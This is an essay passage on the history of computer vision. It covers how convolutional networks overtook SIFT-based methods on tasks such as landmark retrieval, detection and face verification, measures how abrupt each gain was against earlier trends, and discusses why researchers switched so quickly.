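Gordo, Almazán and colleagues (2016), in *End-to-end Learning of Deep Visual Representations for Image Retrieval*, found their pairs with SIFT. They started with about 192,000 of Babenko and colleagues' landmark photographs and prepared them in four steps:

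1. They matched SIFT descriptors between every two photographs of a landmark.
2. They checked whether the matches fitted a single geometric transformation.
3. They linked the photographs that passed, which gave separate groups for views such as the outside and inside of a cathedral.
4. They kept only the largest linked group for each landmark.

The cleaning took about a week on a computer with 32 processor cores and left some 49,000 photographs. It made no real difference when the network learned to name landmarks, but it was crucial for learning to compare them, because training on the full collection made those results significantly worse.

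Filip Radenović and colleagues, working at the same time, also relied on SIFT. They used matched features to build 3D models of landmarks, then chose pairs of photographs that showed many of the same 3D points. As negative examples, they picked non-matching photographs that the network placed close together. Their network reached 79.7% on Oxford5k.

NetVLAD, from Relja Arandjelović and colleagues, took its training pairs from Google Street View pictures of the same places at different times, so it didn't need this kind of matching. It also turned VLAD into a network layer. Ordinary VLAD assigns each descriptor entirely to its nearest word, a choice that changes abruptly and so can't be improved by backpropagation. NetVLAD divides each descriptor among all the words, in proportions that change smoothly. It scored 71.6%.

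Gordo and colleagues similarly rewrote R-MAC as part of a network. Its regions are the same as the region-of-interest pooling in Fast R-CNN, with a fixed grid in place of proposals, and a fully connected layer can perform its later adjustments. They could then train all the weights with a triplet loss. These are their scores on Oxford5k:

| Training | VGG | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 60.3% | 69.4% |
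| Then naming landmarks | 74.2% | 77.7% |
| Then comparing photographs | 79.9% | 84.1% |

Landmark training added 19.6 points to VGG and 14.7 to ResNet-101. After this training, replacing VGG with ResNet-101 added only 4.2. Without it, even ResNet-101, which didn't exist until late 2015, was more than 10 points behind the SIFT systems of 2013. A shortage of suitable training data therefore explains the delay better than weak networks do, although the data helped this much only once researchers had a good way to pool the features.

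### The overtaking in 2016

Gordo and colleagues raised their score to 86.1% by describing each photograph at three sizes. The table shows how networks caught up on Oxford5k. Neural codes and SPoC used whole photographs as queries, which may have raised their scores.

| System | Year | Features | Without post-processing | With post-processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best SIFT system in Razavian and colleagues' table | 2013 | SIFT | 81.7% | – |
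| Neural codes, trained on landmarks | 2014 | network | 54.5% | – |
| SPoC | 2015 | network | 58.9% | – |
| Tolias and Jégou | 2015 | SIFT | – | 89.4% |
| R-MAC | 2016 | network | 66.9% | 77.3% |
| NetVLAD | 2016 | network | 71.6% | – |
| Radenović and colleagues | 2016 | network | 79.7% | 85.0% |
| Gordo and colleagues | 2016 | network | 86.1% | 94.7% |

Most of Gordo and colleagues' lead over the best SIFT system on Oxford5k came from averaging each stored photograph's description with those of its nearest neighbours, a method that earlier researchers had developed for SIFT. This added 4.1 points to the 90.6% they reached with query expansion alone, which was only 1.2 points ahead of Tolias and Hervé Jégou. *Deep Image Retrieval* (2016), an earlier version of the work, used VGG and reached 89.1% with query expansion in Zheng and colleagues' survey, just below the SIFT record. On Paris6k,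 the network-based R-MAC with query expansion already shared the record of 86.5%, which Gordo and colleagues raised to 96.6%.

The difference in computing requirements was much greater. The geometric check in Tolias and Jégou's system took over a second per query, and the system scored 5 points lower without it. The network described each photograph with 2,048 numbers, or 8 kilobytes, and a computer could compare a query with several million of these descriptions in under a second.

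### What local features still did better

Networks had less success with flat printed objects. Chandrasekhar and colleagues tested retrieval on phone photographs of CD covers, books and business cards, taken at various angles. A Fisher vector built on SIFT scored 66%, while four networks scored between 33% and 37%. The deeper VGG did worse than AlexNet, probably because both had been trained on natural photographs.

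This lead came mainly from SIFT's detector, which adjusts for each patch's scale and orientation, rather than from the descriptor itself. When Chandrasekhar and colleagues instead computed SIFT upright on a regular grid, the Fisher vector's score fell to 20%, or 32% with several patch sizes. VGG has no such mechanism for adjusting to scale and orientation, and its accuracy on Holidays dropped steeply once they rotated the queries by more than 10 degrees. Combining its features over rotated copies of the stored photographs restored much of the accuracy but lowered accuracy on upright queries. VGG handled shrunken queries better than any of the Fisher vectors did.

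Combining CNN features with Fisher vectors improved the best score on all four benchmarks tested. On Oxford5k, VGG alone scored 46%, the best Fisher vector 55%, and the combination 59%. Zheng and colleagues still recommended local features such as SIFT for small or partly hidden objects, and thought SIFT could be the better choice for greyscale pictures and for objects whose colour changes strongly.

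## How abrupt were the gains? The same measure on every task

R-CNN raised the best object detection score on VOC 2010 by 13 points, while DeepFace raised the best face verification score by one. The point gains alone don't show which advance was more abrupt, because the two benchmarks use different scales and had been improving at different speeds. It is fairer to compare how long each gain would have taken at the benchmark's earlier rate of progress.

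### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts, a group that studies past technologies to inform forecasts about AI, has applied this idea to trends as different as the height of buildings and the strength of chess programs. The method in AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* amounts to

$D = \dfrac{s_1 - s_0}{g} - t$,

where $s_0$ is the previous best score, $s_1$ is the new one, $g$ is the earlier gain per year and $t$ is the number of years between the two scores. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units, had been rising by 2 units a year, and reaches 800 five years later. The extra 200 units would normally take 100 years, so they came 95 years early. If nothing improves for a century and then a century's worth of normal progress arrives at once, $D$ is zero.

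AI Impacts reports a jump only if it is at least ten years ahead of the trend, and calls it large if it is at least a hundred years ahead. Measuring a jump requires at least two earlier scores to establish a trend.

AI Impacts estimates that AlexNet was 3, 4 or 6 years ahead of the earlier trend, short of the ten-year mark, depending on what is assumed to change steadily. The estimate is 3 years if the error rate should fall by the same number of points each year, and 4 if it should fall by the same percentage, which makes the logarithm of the error a straight line. It is 6 if the reciprocal of the error, which is the average number of images per mistake, should rise by the same amount each year. AI Impacts finds the logarithm and the reciprocal more plausible than the raw error, because cutting the error from 50% to 49% should be easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%.

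The contests of 2010 and 2011 are too few to show which scale fits best. The result is also sensitive to rounding. The rounded error rates given earlier (28%, 26% and 16%) would put AlexNet 4, 6 or 8 years ahead, depending on the scale.

### R-CNN on the VOC photographs

Object detection has a longer record. On the VOC 2010 test images, the contest winner scored 37% in 2010, SegDPM scored 40.4% in 2013, and the published version of R-CNN scored 53.7% in 2014. In points, the calculation is

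$g = \dfrac{40.4 - 37}{3} = 1.133$ and $D = \dfrac{53.7 - 40.4}{1.133} - 1 = 10.7$ years.

For the logarithmic scale, take each score's distance from 100%, which gives 63, 59.6 and 46.3. Then

$g = \dfrac{\ln(63/59.6)}{3} = 0.0185$ and $D = \dfrac{\ln(59.6/46.3)}{0.0185} - 1 = 12.7$ years.

Both results barely pass the ten-year threshold, which would make R-CNN a more abrupt advance than AlexNet. But the contest winner's 37% is rounded. The exact score could be anywhere from 36.5% to just under 37.5%, which would put R-CNN between 9 and 13 years ahead, measured in percentage points.

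The choice of earlier trend affects the result even more. The next table repeats the calculation with other records from the same period, using R-CNN's published scores without the VGG network.

| Earlier trend | R-CNN | Years ahead, in points | Years ahead, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC 2010 images: 37% (2010) to 40.4% (2013) | 53.7% | 10.7 | 12.7 |
| VOC 2007 images: 29.0% (2010) to 41.7% (2013) | 58.5% | 3.0 | 4.2 |
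| Contest winners: 17% (2007) to 40.9% (2012) | 53.3% | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Contest winners: 37% (2010) to 40.9% (2012) | 53.3% | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Contest winners: 41% (2011) to 41% (2012) | 53.3% | no limit | no limit |

R-CNN's lead over the best engineered detector was larger on VOC 2007 than on VOC 2010, but it equaled only 3 or 4 years of progress at the engineered detectors' earlier pace. That pace had been faster on VOC 2007, mostly because of Regionlets.

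The last row of the table can't be used to calculate how many years ahead of the trend R-CNN was, because its trend is flat. It is still arguably the fairest comparison between contests, since the VOC data for 2011 and 2012 were identical, according to *Detection datasets results*. A nearly flat trend would be little better, because small differences in its slope change the result greatly. R-CNN scored 12.4 points higher on VOC 2012 than the contest winner had two years earlier. If scores had been rising by 1 point a year, R-CNN would have been 10 years ahead. At half a point a year it would have been 23 years ahead, and at a tenth of a point, 122.

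Differences that small are close to the limit of what the test could measure. Everingham, Eslami and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing a new test set at random from the original images, with repeats allowed, and scoring each detector again. The best bicycle detector of 2012 had scored 54.5%, but 95% of its resampled scores fell between 51.7% and 57.3%. Averaging over twenty classes reduces the uncertainty to perhaps 0.7 points either way, if errors in different classes are independent. A yearly gain of half a point could therefore easily be due to which photographs happened to be in the test, and so could the number of years calculated from it.

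### Six tasks side by side

The share of the remaining error that a new system removes is a steadier measure, because it doesn't require an earlier trend. The next table gives this share for the first network-based system that clearly led each benchmark. For segmentation that is SDS, because the earlier combination of R-CNN's features with O2P's regions only tied with O2P. "First attempt" means the earliest deep network with a published score on the benchmark. The months are approximate because some papers are dated only by year. The final column gives the share of the error left by the first clear leader that later systems removed within two years. No paper reports these shares, years or months. They come from simple arithmetic on the published scores and dates.

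| Task | Best engineered system | First network to lead | Error removed | Years ahead of trend | Months from first attempt to lead | Error removed in the next two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, VOC 2010 | 40.4% | 53.7% (R-CNN, published version) | 22% | 10.7 to 12.7 | under 12 | 71% (VOC 2012, from the first version) |
| Segmentation, VOC 2012 | 47.8% | 51.6% (SDS) | 7% | about −1 | about 8 | 58% |
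| Face verification, LFW | 96.33% | 97.35% (DeepFace) | 28% | −0.6 to −0.1 | about 24 | 86% |
| Pose, Leeds | 69.2% | 75.0% (Chen and Yuille) | 19% | 0.4 to 0.7 | about 7 | 55% (MPII) |
| Pedestrians, Caltech miss rate | 17.1% | 11.7% (CompACT-Deep) | 32% | 1.0 to 1.4 | over 24 | 24% (one year) |
| Retrieval, Oxford5k | 89.4% | 94.7% (Gordo and colleagues) | 50% | – | about 30 | – |

Detection is the only task on which the first network to lead was more than a year and a half ahead of the earlier trend. If error is assumed to fall at a constant percentage rate, DeepFace arrived almost exactly when the earlier trend would have reached its score. Chen and Yuille's pose system was only months early. In pedestrian detection, an engineered system lowered the record from 22.5% in 2014 to 17.1% in 2015, and a network then lowered it by another 5.4 points. The earlier retrieval records don't form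 a consistent series, because some include post-processing and others don't.

SDS was about a year behind the earlier trend in segmentation accuracy. Everingham and colleagues report that the 2012 winner scored 4 points more than the 2011 winner, and that the best accuracy had risen at a steady pace every year. At that rate, engineered systems would have gained another 8 points by 2014, twice as much as SDS did. Within months, FCN became the second network to lead, beating SDS by 10.6 points. This was the largest jump in segmentation, equal to almost four years of progress at the average rate from 2011 to SDS.

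Retrieval had the largest share of its error removed, 50%, but much of that gain didn't come from learned features. Gordo and colleagues also averaged over neighbouring photographs, a method they adopted from SIFT systems, and without it the share would have been 11%.

The delay between the first attempt and taking the lead also depends on what counts as an attempt. Researchers in pedestrian detection had tried small networks for years, but they first tested a network pre-trained on ImageNet in January 2015, less than a year before CompACT-Deep took the lead.

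### What distorts the comparison

How abrupt a gain looks can depend on which publications are counted. In conference papers alone, the VOC 2010 record rose in a single step from 40.4% to the 53.7% in *Rich Feature Hierarchies* (2014), the conference version of the R-CNN paper. But seven months earlier, Girshick and colleagues had released a version of the paper that reported 43.5%.

Counting that version splits the ten-year jump into two jumps of less than five years each. Its score of 43.5% is 3.1 points above SegDPM's, which equals 2.7 years of progress measured in points, or 2.9 on the logarithmic scale. With that score included in the record, the earlier trend becomes 2.2 points a year, and the conference version is 3.7 years ahead in points, or 4.5 on the logarithmic scale. The first version also removed only 5% of SegDPM's remaining error, less than SDS removed in segmentation.

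Every research group also has intermediate results that it never publishes. Box regression, better cropping and a higher learning rate probably improved R-CNN at different times. If the group had released a new version after each change, the record would have climbed in even smaller steps. The same is true of engineered systems, so published records can jump abruptly in either case even when the underlying work was gradual.

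Outside training data also affects the comparison. Huh and colleagues list 41.3% on VOC 2007 for a network trained without ImageNet, just below the 41.7% of Regionlets, so the network wouldn't have taken the lead if both methods had used the same training data.

A ten-year jump may be impossible to achieve or detect when scores are already near perfect. Engineered systems had been cutting the error on LFW by 29% a year. A system ten years ahead of that trend in 2014 would have made only about five mistakes in 6,000 pairs, and some of the pairs had wrong labels. VOC detection had a similar limit even though its scores were low. At the contests' average gain of 4.8 points a year, a detector needed about 98% in 2014 to be ten years ahead. The ten-year threshold suits measures with centuries of data, such as ship size, better than benchmarks that last six or seven years.

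Label errors can also lower the highest score anyone can reach. If nobody could exceed 98% on Oxford5k, Gordo and colleagues removed 62% of the removable error instead of 50%. The same limit on VOC 2010 would raise R-CNN's share only from 22% to 23%, because scores there were so far below the limit.

Finally, these six tasks are not a random sample, since they are well known partly because networks took them over. AI Impacts' much wider collection has the same problem, because AI Impacts deliberately looked for trends likely to contain jumps. In its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), 12 of 38 trends contain a clear jump of at least a hundred years. Using a different list, *a prior for technological discontinuities* estimates that only about 4 in 50 technologies would have one, and suggests that even this may be too many. AI Impacts included AlexNet because it looked like a promising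 case, but its jump was still less than ten years.

### Do research incentives smooth the curve?

Progress may have come in small steps partly because researchers had little reason to aim for larger ones. In *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks*, Greenblatt notes that the ImageNet record improved smoothly for years, although only a handful of important ideas lay behind the gains. Growing computing power explains part of this smoothness. Greenblatt thinks another part comes from researchers who tune a system until it beats the current record and then stop.

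Greenblatt's example is batch normalisation, a method that makes deep networks easier to train. Removing it from a later network would make that network perform much worse, even after retuning. But the paper that introduced it lowered the record error only from 4.94% to 4.82%. On this view, the benchmark curve reflected how much improvement researchers needed in order to publish, and greatly understated how useful the idea was.

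Everingham and colleagues had noticed similar incentives in the VOC contests. They thought an entrant could do well by slightly improving on the previous year's winner, and they tried to counter this with novelty prizes and invited talks.

The history of R-CNN fits Greenblatt's argument fairly well, since the first version led by just enough to set a record and a larger gain followed within months. But the researchers may not have known at first how to train these networks well. FCN's inventors, for instance, would presumably have updated the weights more often from the start if they had known how much it helped.

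Readers who replied to Greenblatt accepted that incentives add data points to a curve but doubted that they prevent jumps. If a single change raises a score by ten points, the first group to try it gains all ten, whether or not it needed them. Greenblatt makes an exception for such cases and gives ResNet as a probable example. Another reader argued that the first few innovations in a technology tend to be the most abrupt. The steps that let aeroplanes fly more than a few kilometres were large, while airliners now improve only modestly from year to year. By that reasoning, the biggest jumps should come when networks are new to a task, so R-CNN's early gains are more relevant than a decade of ImageNet records.

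Incentives can also make progress look more abrupt than it is. Everingham and colleagues worried that researchers would discard promising new methods "before they have a chance to mature" because established methods still scored higher. When researchers do keep working on a new method, its gains don't appear in the record scores until it passes the old one. If reviewers rejected early convolutional networks, as LeCun recalls, the record scores would have missed some of the networks' improvement in the same way.

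### A jump within a task and a wave across tasks

A new method can take over many benchmarks in quick succession even when the scores on a single benchmark follow their trend. At the start of November 2013, engineered systems led all six benchmarks in the table. Systems with network features led one at the end of 2013, four at the end of 2014, five at the end of 2015 and all six at the end of 2016. Three years is a short time for the leading method to change on six tasks that had developed largely separately, even though most of the networks' first leads were small.

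Progress also sped up after most of the takeovers. Detection scores on VOC 2012 rose by about 20 points a year in the two years after the first R-CNN, four times the average pace of the contests. Segmentation gained 14 points a year in the two years after SDS, compared with 4 before. In face verification, FaceNet made 86% fewer errors than DeepFace after about a year, while engineered systems had cut errors by 29% a year. Pedestrian detection was an exception. Its best miss rate fell by 24% in the year after CompACT-Deep, the same as between 2014 and Checkerboards.

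Some of the acceleration in detection came from ResNet and COCO's extra labels. Codesota's *Pascal VOC 2012* lists 74.9% for SSD with VGG instead of ResNet, trained on VOC's own detection images without COCO's labels. If progress had ended with that result, detectors after the first R-CNN would have removed 56% of its remaining error instead of 71%, which is still a gain of roughly 16 points a year.

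A small jump followed by faster progress is common in the history of technology. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes the discovery of a new family of superconductors in 1986. Record operating temperatures had been rising by about 0.4 kelvin a year, and afterwards rose by 5.7 kelvin a year. Grace ​concludes that the new technology brought a new rate of progress more than a single jump. The first R-CNN was similar, because its small lead was followed by much faster progress than before.

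Grace's account of transatlantic travel may also explain why some late takeovers were large. Early aeroplanes became faster every year, but ships held the record for crossing the Atlantic until a plane could fly the whole distance. By the time one did, in 1919, planes had improved so much that it crossed about four times as fast as the best liner. Networks likewise kept improving on other tasks while they lacked suitable training data for retrieval. By the time Gordo and colleagues had cleaned their landmark photographs, they could start from ResNet-101, a far deeper network than AlexNet.

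Networks took the lead on one task after another in quick succession, and progress was faster afterward, which supports the sudden-replacement account. But the results don't show that networks generally broke with the trend when they first took the lead. The best single example of such a break, R-CNN on VOC 2010, depends on leaving out the first version of the paper.

The evidence for continuous progress is strongest in face verification and pose estimation, where the first leading networks appeared within a year of when the earlier trend would have reached the same score. But if progress was continuous, it is harder to explain why it sped up on several tasks at about the same time.

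A common cause would explain the timing, since researchers on all these tasks gained access to the same graphics processors and most could reuse the same pre-trained networks. The favourable-conditions account predicts a wave without requiring a large jump on any one benchmark. It also fits the late takeover in retrieval, where ImageNet's labels were least suitable. It fits pedestrian detection less well, because a pre-trained AlexNet was available long before anyone reported trying it there.

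## Why did researchers switch so fast?

Only one of the six teams in the 2012 ImageNet contest used a convolutional network. In 2013 the "vast majority" of entries used one, and in 2014 almost all teams did, according to the organisers' history, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014).

Some of this change came from new people. The 2013 contest attracted 24 teams, more than the previous three contests combined. Of the five groups that AlexNet had beaten, only Oxford, Amsterdam and Tokyo came back. The Xerox group, which had won in 2011 with engineered features, did not return.

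Conference papers changed more slowly. The vision researcher Jordi Pont-Tuset counted the papers at CVPR and ICCV, two of the main vision conferences, whose titles contained "deep", "CNN", "convolutional" or "neural network":

| Conference | Papers | Matching titles | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVPR 2013 | 471 | 4 | 0.8% |
| ICCV 2013 | 455 | 7 | 1.5% |
| CVPR 2014 | 540 | 20 | 3.7% |
| CVPR 2015 | 602 | 87 | 14.5% |
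| ICCV 2015 | 526 | 76 | 14.4% |
| CVPR 2016 | 643 | 151 | 23.5% |

These shares are too low, because many papers that used networks, such as the R-CNN paper at CVPR 2014, had none of the four terms in their titles. Feigin (2015), in *Reflections on CVPR 2015*, had the impression that at least 75% of that year's papers used neural networks or were about them, about five times the share in the title count. The growth rate is probably more reliable than the shares themselves. The number of matching titles at CVPR rose fivefold in 2014, more than fourfold in 2015 and less than twofold in 2016.

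In *Deep learning, deep change?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2018) searched abstracts instead of titles, using an algorithm that finds groups of words that often occur together. Among about 134,000 computer science papers from the preprint site arXiv, the share on deep learning rose from 3% before 2012 to 15% afterwards, and computer vision was among the subjects that changed most. The 15% is an average over several years of rapid growth, so the share was higher by the end of the period.

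Contest entrants therefore switched within about a year, while vision research as a whole took at least three.

### Gains large enough to copy

Malik had left the 2012 workshop unsure whether other groups could replicate AlexNet, but nine of the 18 teams that entered the 2013 classification contest had lower error rates than AlexNet's 16.4%. Oxford's error fell from 27.0% to 15.2% in a year, and Amsterdam's from 29.6% to 14.3%. The size of the gain is probably enough to explain why a team that wanted to win this contest would switch. A short retrospective, Entropic Thoughts' *What Does an AI Revolution Look Like?*, similarly argues that the first results were so far above the apparent ceiling of the older methods that almost everyone adopted deep learning the next year.

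This explanation is weaker for the other tasks, where the first networks to lead, such as the first R-CNN and DeepFace, were often only slightly ahead. The researchers behind these systems had also started work before any network led on their benchmark. They must have been betting that the ImageNet result would carry over, which participants at the workshop had disputed.

The 2013 ImageNet detection contest gave researchers little reason to switch. The Amsterdam team won with 22.6%, using engineered colour descriptors, a spatial pyramid and selective search. It used a convolutional network only to rescore the results. Toronto's network-based entry scored 11.5%, one point more than an entry from Sun Yat-sen University that drew on deformable part models. Even so, most of the teams had tried networks.

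Large gains better explain why later researchers switched. By the summer of 2015, R-CNN's successors had a wide lead in detection, as did FCN and DeepLab in segmentation. A blog post about that year's CVPR, copied at cur.at, compares convolutional networks to earlier bandwagons in vision but calls them more than a trend because "the non-CNN competition is getting crushed".

### What an attempt cost

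Someone has to make a risky first attempt before others have gains to copy, and these attempts had become easy, largely because of Caffe, the software library that R-CNN used. In *Caffe*, Jia, Shelhamer and colleagues (2014) describe a free library that separates the description of a network from the code that runs it, so a researcher could change the layers without writing new code for a graphics card. The library came with trained reference models, and its users shared more through a web page called the Model Zoo.

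Jia and colleagues report that Caffe could process over 40 million images a day on one graphics card, or about 2.5 milliseconds per image. At that speed, computing off-the-shelf features for all 11,540 training and validation images of VOC 2012 would take about half a minute. R-CNN was far slower, at 13 seconds per image, because it processed 2,000 crops of each one, but it could still process the same images in less than two days.

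Fine-tuning also took little time or hardware. Girshick and colleagues adapted their network to the 200 classes of ImageNet's detection task in 13 hours on a single Nvidia card. When they wanted to try VGG, they downloaded its weights from the Model Zoo and repeated their usual procedure, except that they trained on 24 examples at a time instead of 128 so that the larger network would fit in the card's memory. Switching to VGG raised their score on VOC 2007 by 7.5 points.

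The switch depended on graphics processors, which manufacturers had developed for video games. Drawing a scene means doing the same arithmetic on many pixels, and a convolution also repeats the same arithmetic across a grid. Suppose a layer applies 100 filters to a 50-by-50 grid with 100 channels, and each filter covers 3 by 3 positions. Each output needs 3 × 3 × 100 = 900 multiplications, and there are 100 × 50 × 50 = 250,000 outputs, for a total of 225 million multiplications. No output depends on another, so a graphics processor can compute thousands of them at once.

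According to Cardon and colleagues, researchers who ran backpropagation on graphics cards in 2009 trained networks up to 70 times faster. At that ratio, R-CNN's 13 hours of fine-tuning would have taken more than five weeks on an ordinary processor. The difference was much smaller for running a network that someone else had already trained. R-CNN took only about four times as long to process an image on an ordinary processor, so even a group without a graphics card could test the features.

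Sara Hooker's essay *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Neural networks are one of her main examples. Decades passed before a suitable chip existed for them, and it came from an unrelated industry. On this view, the hand-engineered systems might have lasted longer if the cheap processors of 2012 had suited a different kind of computation.

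Both sides could use the hardware, however. The Amsterdam group had already used a graphics processor in 2011 to train the SVM in its ImageNet entry. Hooker's argument therefore better explains why networks took so long to become competitive than why they then scored higher.

Hand-engineered methods already had public code. Felzenszwalb's group had released its deformable part models, and in 2015 Andrea Vedaldi won a prize at ICCV for VLFeat, a free library that included SIFT, according to *ICCV 2015, Day 2* (2015). Public trained networks can't explain the rush into the 2013 ImageNet contest either, because OverFeat, one of the first that researchers could download, was an entry in that contest. Public code and trained networks did more to spread convolutional networks to other tasks afterwards.

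### Benchmarks as referees

Vision researchers had agreed on how to measure success well before the dispute over networks began. About a year after Malik asked Hinton for results on vision researchers' own datasets, R-CNN had been scored against the hidden test labels of one of them, PASCAL VOC. That made the result hard to dispute, though sceptics could still question what it meant.

According to *Academic competitions* (2023), the ImageNet contest spurred the advances in network design and gave researchers a solid place to test them, though it didn't produce them itself.

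A benchmark does less to settle a dispute when the competing methods score about the same. If LeCun remembers correctly why CVPR rejected his segmentation network in 2011, matching the best existing accuracy was not enough to overcome the reviewers' expectations. Overcoming them took a large lead on a benchmark the reviewers respected.

The choice of test also isn't neutral. Drawing on philosophy of science, Ravit Dotan and Smitha Milli argue in *Value-Laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2020) that the rise of a new type of model reinforces itself, because it changes how researchers judge all models. In their view, as deep learning rose, researchers increasingly tested models in settings with plentiful data and computing power. That preference has social consequences, since it favours organisations that can collect personal data and pay for large computers.

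The rules of the vision contests partly support this argument. No entry in the 2012 VOC detection contest used outside data, but after R-CNN, researchers routinely compared detectors pre-trained on ImageNet with older ones trained only on VOC images. That comparison favoured the networks, whose early lead on VOC depended on ImageNet. In 2014 the ImageNet organisers added separate tracks for entries that used outside data, and most detection teams in those tracks also trained on the classification photographs.

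But the change of rules didn't decide the 2014 contest, because networks were by then winning under both sets of rules, at least with a training set as large as ImageNet's. The National University of Singapore used the R-CNN framework to win the detection track without outside data, scoring 37.2%. Amsterdam's detector gained 3.4 points from the classification photographs and almost six from changes its developers had made to their method since 2013.

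### One tool for many tasks

In 2012, a pedestrian detection specialist worked with boosted trees on edge channels, a face researcher with local binary patterns, and a pose researcher with tree-structured models of body parts. Expertise in one of these methods helped little with the others. A researcher who learned to train a convolutional network could apply that skill to all three problems. The people who built Caffe, a software library for training these networks, moved between tasks in this way. DeCAF, R-CNN and the fully convolutional network each had a lead author who also worked on Caffe, and the three papers covered classification, detection and segmentation within little more than a year.

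The 2014 ImageNet contest shows how quickly others adopted one of these designs, R-CNN. The organisers' tables list detection scores for fourteen teams. Besides R-CNN's own developers, eight of these teams, including the Singapore team, cite the R-CNN paper as a key reference, though its first version was less than a year old. In the same contest, a Google team won both image classification and the detection category that allowed outside data.

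Deep learning had its own session at CVPR 2015, but Szeliski (2015) noted in *Microsoft's Rick Szeliski previews CVPR 2015* that papers about it were also scattered through the rest of the programme. This was partly because an improvement made for one task could help with others. VGG's designers built it to classify photographs, but it also helped researchers working on detection, segmentation and retrieval.

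SIFT had also served several tasks, including classification, retrieval and detection. But Lowe had fixed its main settings in 2004, and later researchers mostly improved how they combined its descriptors. Network features themselves, by contrast, kept improving, so a researcher who switched in 2013 could expect to benefit from other people's work for years.

### Companies and careers

Cardon and colleagues write that companies played an important part in the revival. AT&T, then Google, Facebook and Baidu, gave neural network researchers problems, computing power and datasets on which their method did well. Companies also hired researchers, as the ImageNet entry lists show. Two of the eight people on a Google team in 2014 had entered with university teams in 2013. Yangqing Jia, Caffe's main developer, had been on a Berkeley team, and Pierre Sermanet had been on New York University's OverFeat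 team.

Klinger and colleagues found that the regions most specialised in deep learning tended to have both research and related industry. They also found that the leading regions' share of the research fell suddenly around 2012 and then rose again. This suggests that the field was easy for newcomers to enter at first and harder later, although computer science papers in general showed the same pattern.

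In the early years, researchers could succeed without much money. In the 2014 classification contest, Andrew Howard, the only person listed on his team, had an error of 8.11%, not meaningfully different from the 8.06% of a team at Microsoft Research. Oxford's two-person team did better than both, with 7.32%. R-CNN also came from a university, Berkeley. In face verification, where Facebook and Google had the largest collections of photographs, a university group in Hong Kong beat Facebook's DeepFace using less than a twentieth as much data.

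Most counts of papers with industry authors cover years after the switch. *Industry and Academic Research in Computer Vision* (2021) cites informal studies of ICML, which found that the share of papers with an industry author rose from 20–25% in 2017 to 45% in 2018. Another count, covering ICML and NeurIPS in 2019, found only 22%. These figures are too late and too noisy to show whether companies caused the change in computer vision or joined it once it was under way.

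The prospect of more citations may have mattered as much as salaries. *Do top conferences contain well cited papers or junk?* (2019) finds that the median poster paper from CVPR 2008 had 19 citations after five years, and the median one from CVPR 2014 had 43. Seven papers from CVPR 2014 had more than 1,000 citations after five years, while no 2008 paper from any of the seven conferences in the study had that many. The whole field was growing, so the switch to networks can't explain all of the increase. But in Klinger and colleagues' data, deep learning papers received an average of 6.2 citations a year, compared with 2.5 for other papers.

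Fashion was also part of the reason researchers switched so fast, though it doesn't explain why the change lasted. Feigin lists SVMs, Bayesian methods and random forests as earlier enthusiasms that had come and gone, and wonders how soon the next one will arrive.

### Why it didn't happen in the 1990s

Convolutional networks could already find faces in the 1990s, but most vision researchers didn't adopt them then. The basic method was the same in 2013 to 2016, so comparing the two periods helps show which conditions mattered to the switch.

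| | 1990s | 2013 to 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images | 9,298 postal digits in one of LeCun's datasets | 1.2 million photographs in the ImageNet contest |
| Hardware | ordinary processors | graphics cards |
| Know-how | a few specialist laboratories | public code and trained networks |
| What a trained network offered | a detector for one kind of object | features for many tasks |
| Position of SVMs | new, and strong on small datasets | little progress on ImageNet in 2011 |

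The face detectors were small networks. Girshick and colleagues note that they typically had only two convolutional and pooling layers, which kept their features fine enough to locate a face. A detector that worked well on faces was of little use for finding cars or chairs. Other researchers would have had to collect their own images and train a new network, and few knew how. Cardon and colleagues date the lean years from 1995 to 2007, and a vision researcher told them that only five laboratories in the world could make the networks work during that period.

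SVMs were easier to train than neural networks and had a stronger mathematical foundation. Training an SVM is a convex problem, which means its error surface is shaped like a bowl, and any procedure that keeps going downhill reaches the lowest point. Training a neural network offers no such guarantee, because it can stop in a local minimum. According to one of Cardon and colleagues' interviewees, supporters of SVMs raised this objection against paper after paper.

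In 2007, after the NIPS machine learning conference turned down their papers, the neural network researchers organised their own meeting at a Vancouver hotel. LeCun gave a talk there called "Who Is Afraid of Non-convex Loss Functions?" and presented several comparisons in which networks beat SVMs. He argued that if a method keeps working without a theoretical guarantee, the theory is a poor fit. Researchers who preferred SVMs had reasonable grounds, because SVMs came with such a guarantee and often did as well as networks or better on the small datasets of the time.

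Cardon and colleagues conclude that networks needed more than a better scientific model to win. Their supporters also had to change what counted as a good test, from small datasets and elegant proofs to accurate predictions on large, messy collections. Dotan and Milli make a similar argument. The argument fits the debate within machine learning better than the one in vision, where researchers had been testing their methods on PASCAL VOC's ordinary Flickr photographs since 2007.

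Researchers needed more data and faster chips before they could switch, but these were not enough. By 2010, a group could have trained a large network for the first ImageNet contest, using its more than one million labelled photographs and graphics cards that others had already used for backpropagation. Nobody entered such a network until 2012, but a year after AlexNet's success, most entrants used one. Between 2010 and 2012, researchers probably lacked confidence that the method would work and the skill to make it work. AlexNet's convincing demonstration gave them that confidence and encouraged many to learn the skill.

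### The tasks that switched late

Pedestrian detection and image retrieval provide a further test, because researchers in these areas could use the same software, hardware and trained networks as everyone else.

The ease of trying convolutional networks doesn't explain well why image retrieval and pedestrian detection were slow to switch. Retrieval researchers tested off-the-shelf networks as early as 2014, but SIFT-based methods still scored highest on Oxford5k for another two years. Pedestrian detection researchers could have run the same test then, but didn't report one until January 2015. Shared benchmarks don't explain the delays either, since both tasks had respected ones.

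The size of the gains fits the timing of the switch better. On the Caltech pedestrian benchmark, AlexNet's first result was slightly worse than the best engineered detector's, so specialists had no reason to abandon their methods. They switched after CompACT-Deep and DeepParts outperformed engineered detectors by a wide margin. In image retrieval, SIFT systems were still far ahead in 2014, so researchers had good reason to keep them.

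Gains came late in pedestrian detection and landmark retrieval because these tasks required the most adaptation of a general-purpose network. Researchers could download a trained network quickly, but they took much longer to work out how to give it finer features for small pedestrians or a suitable collection of landmark photographs to train on.
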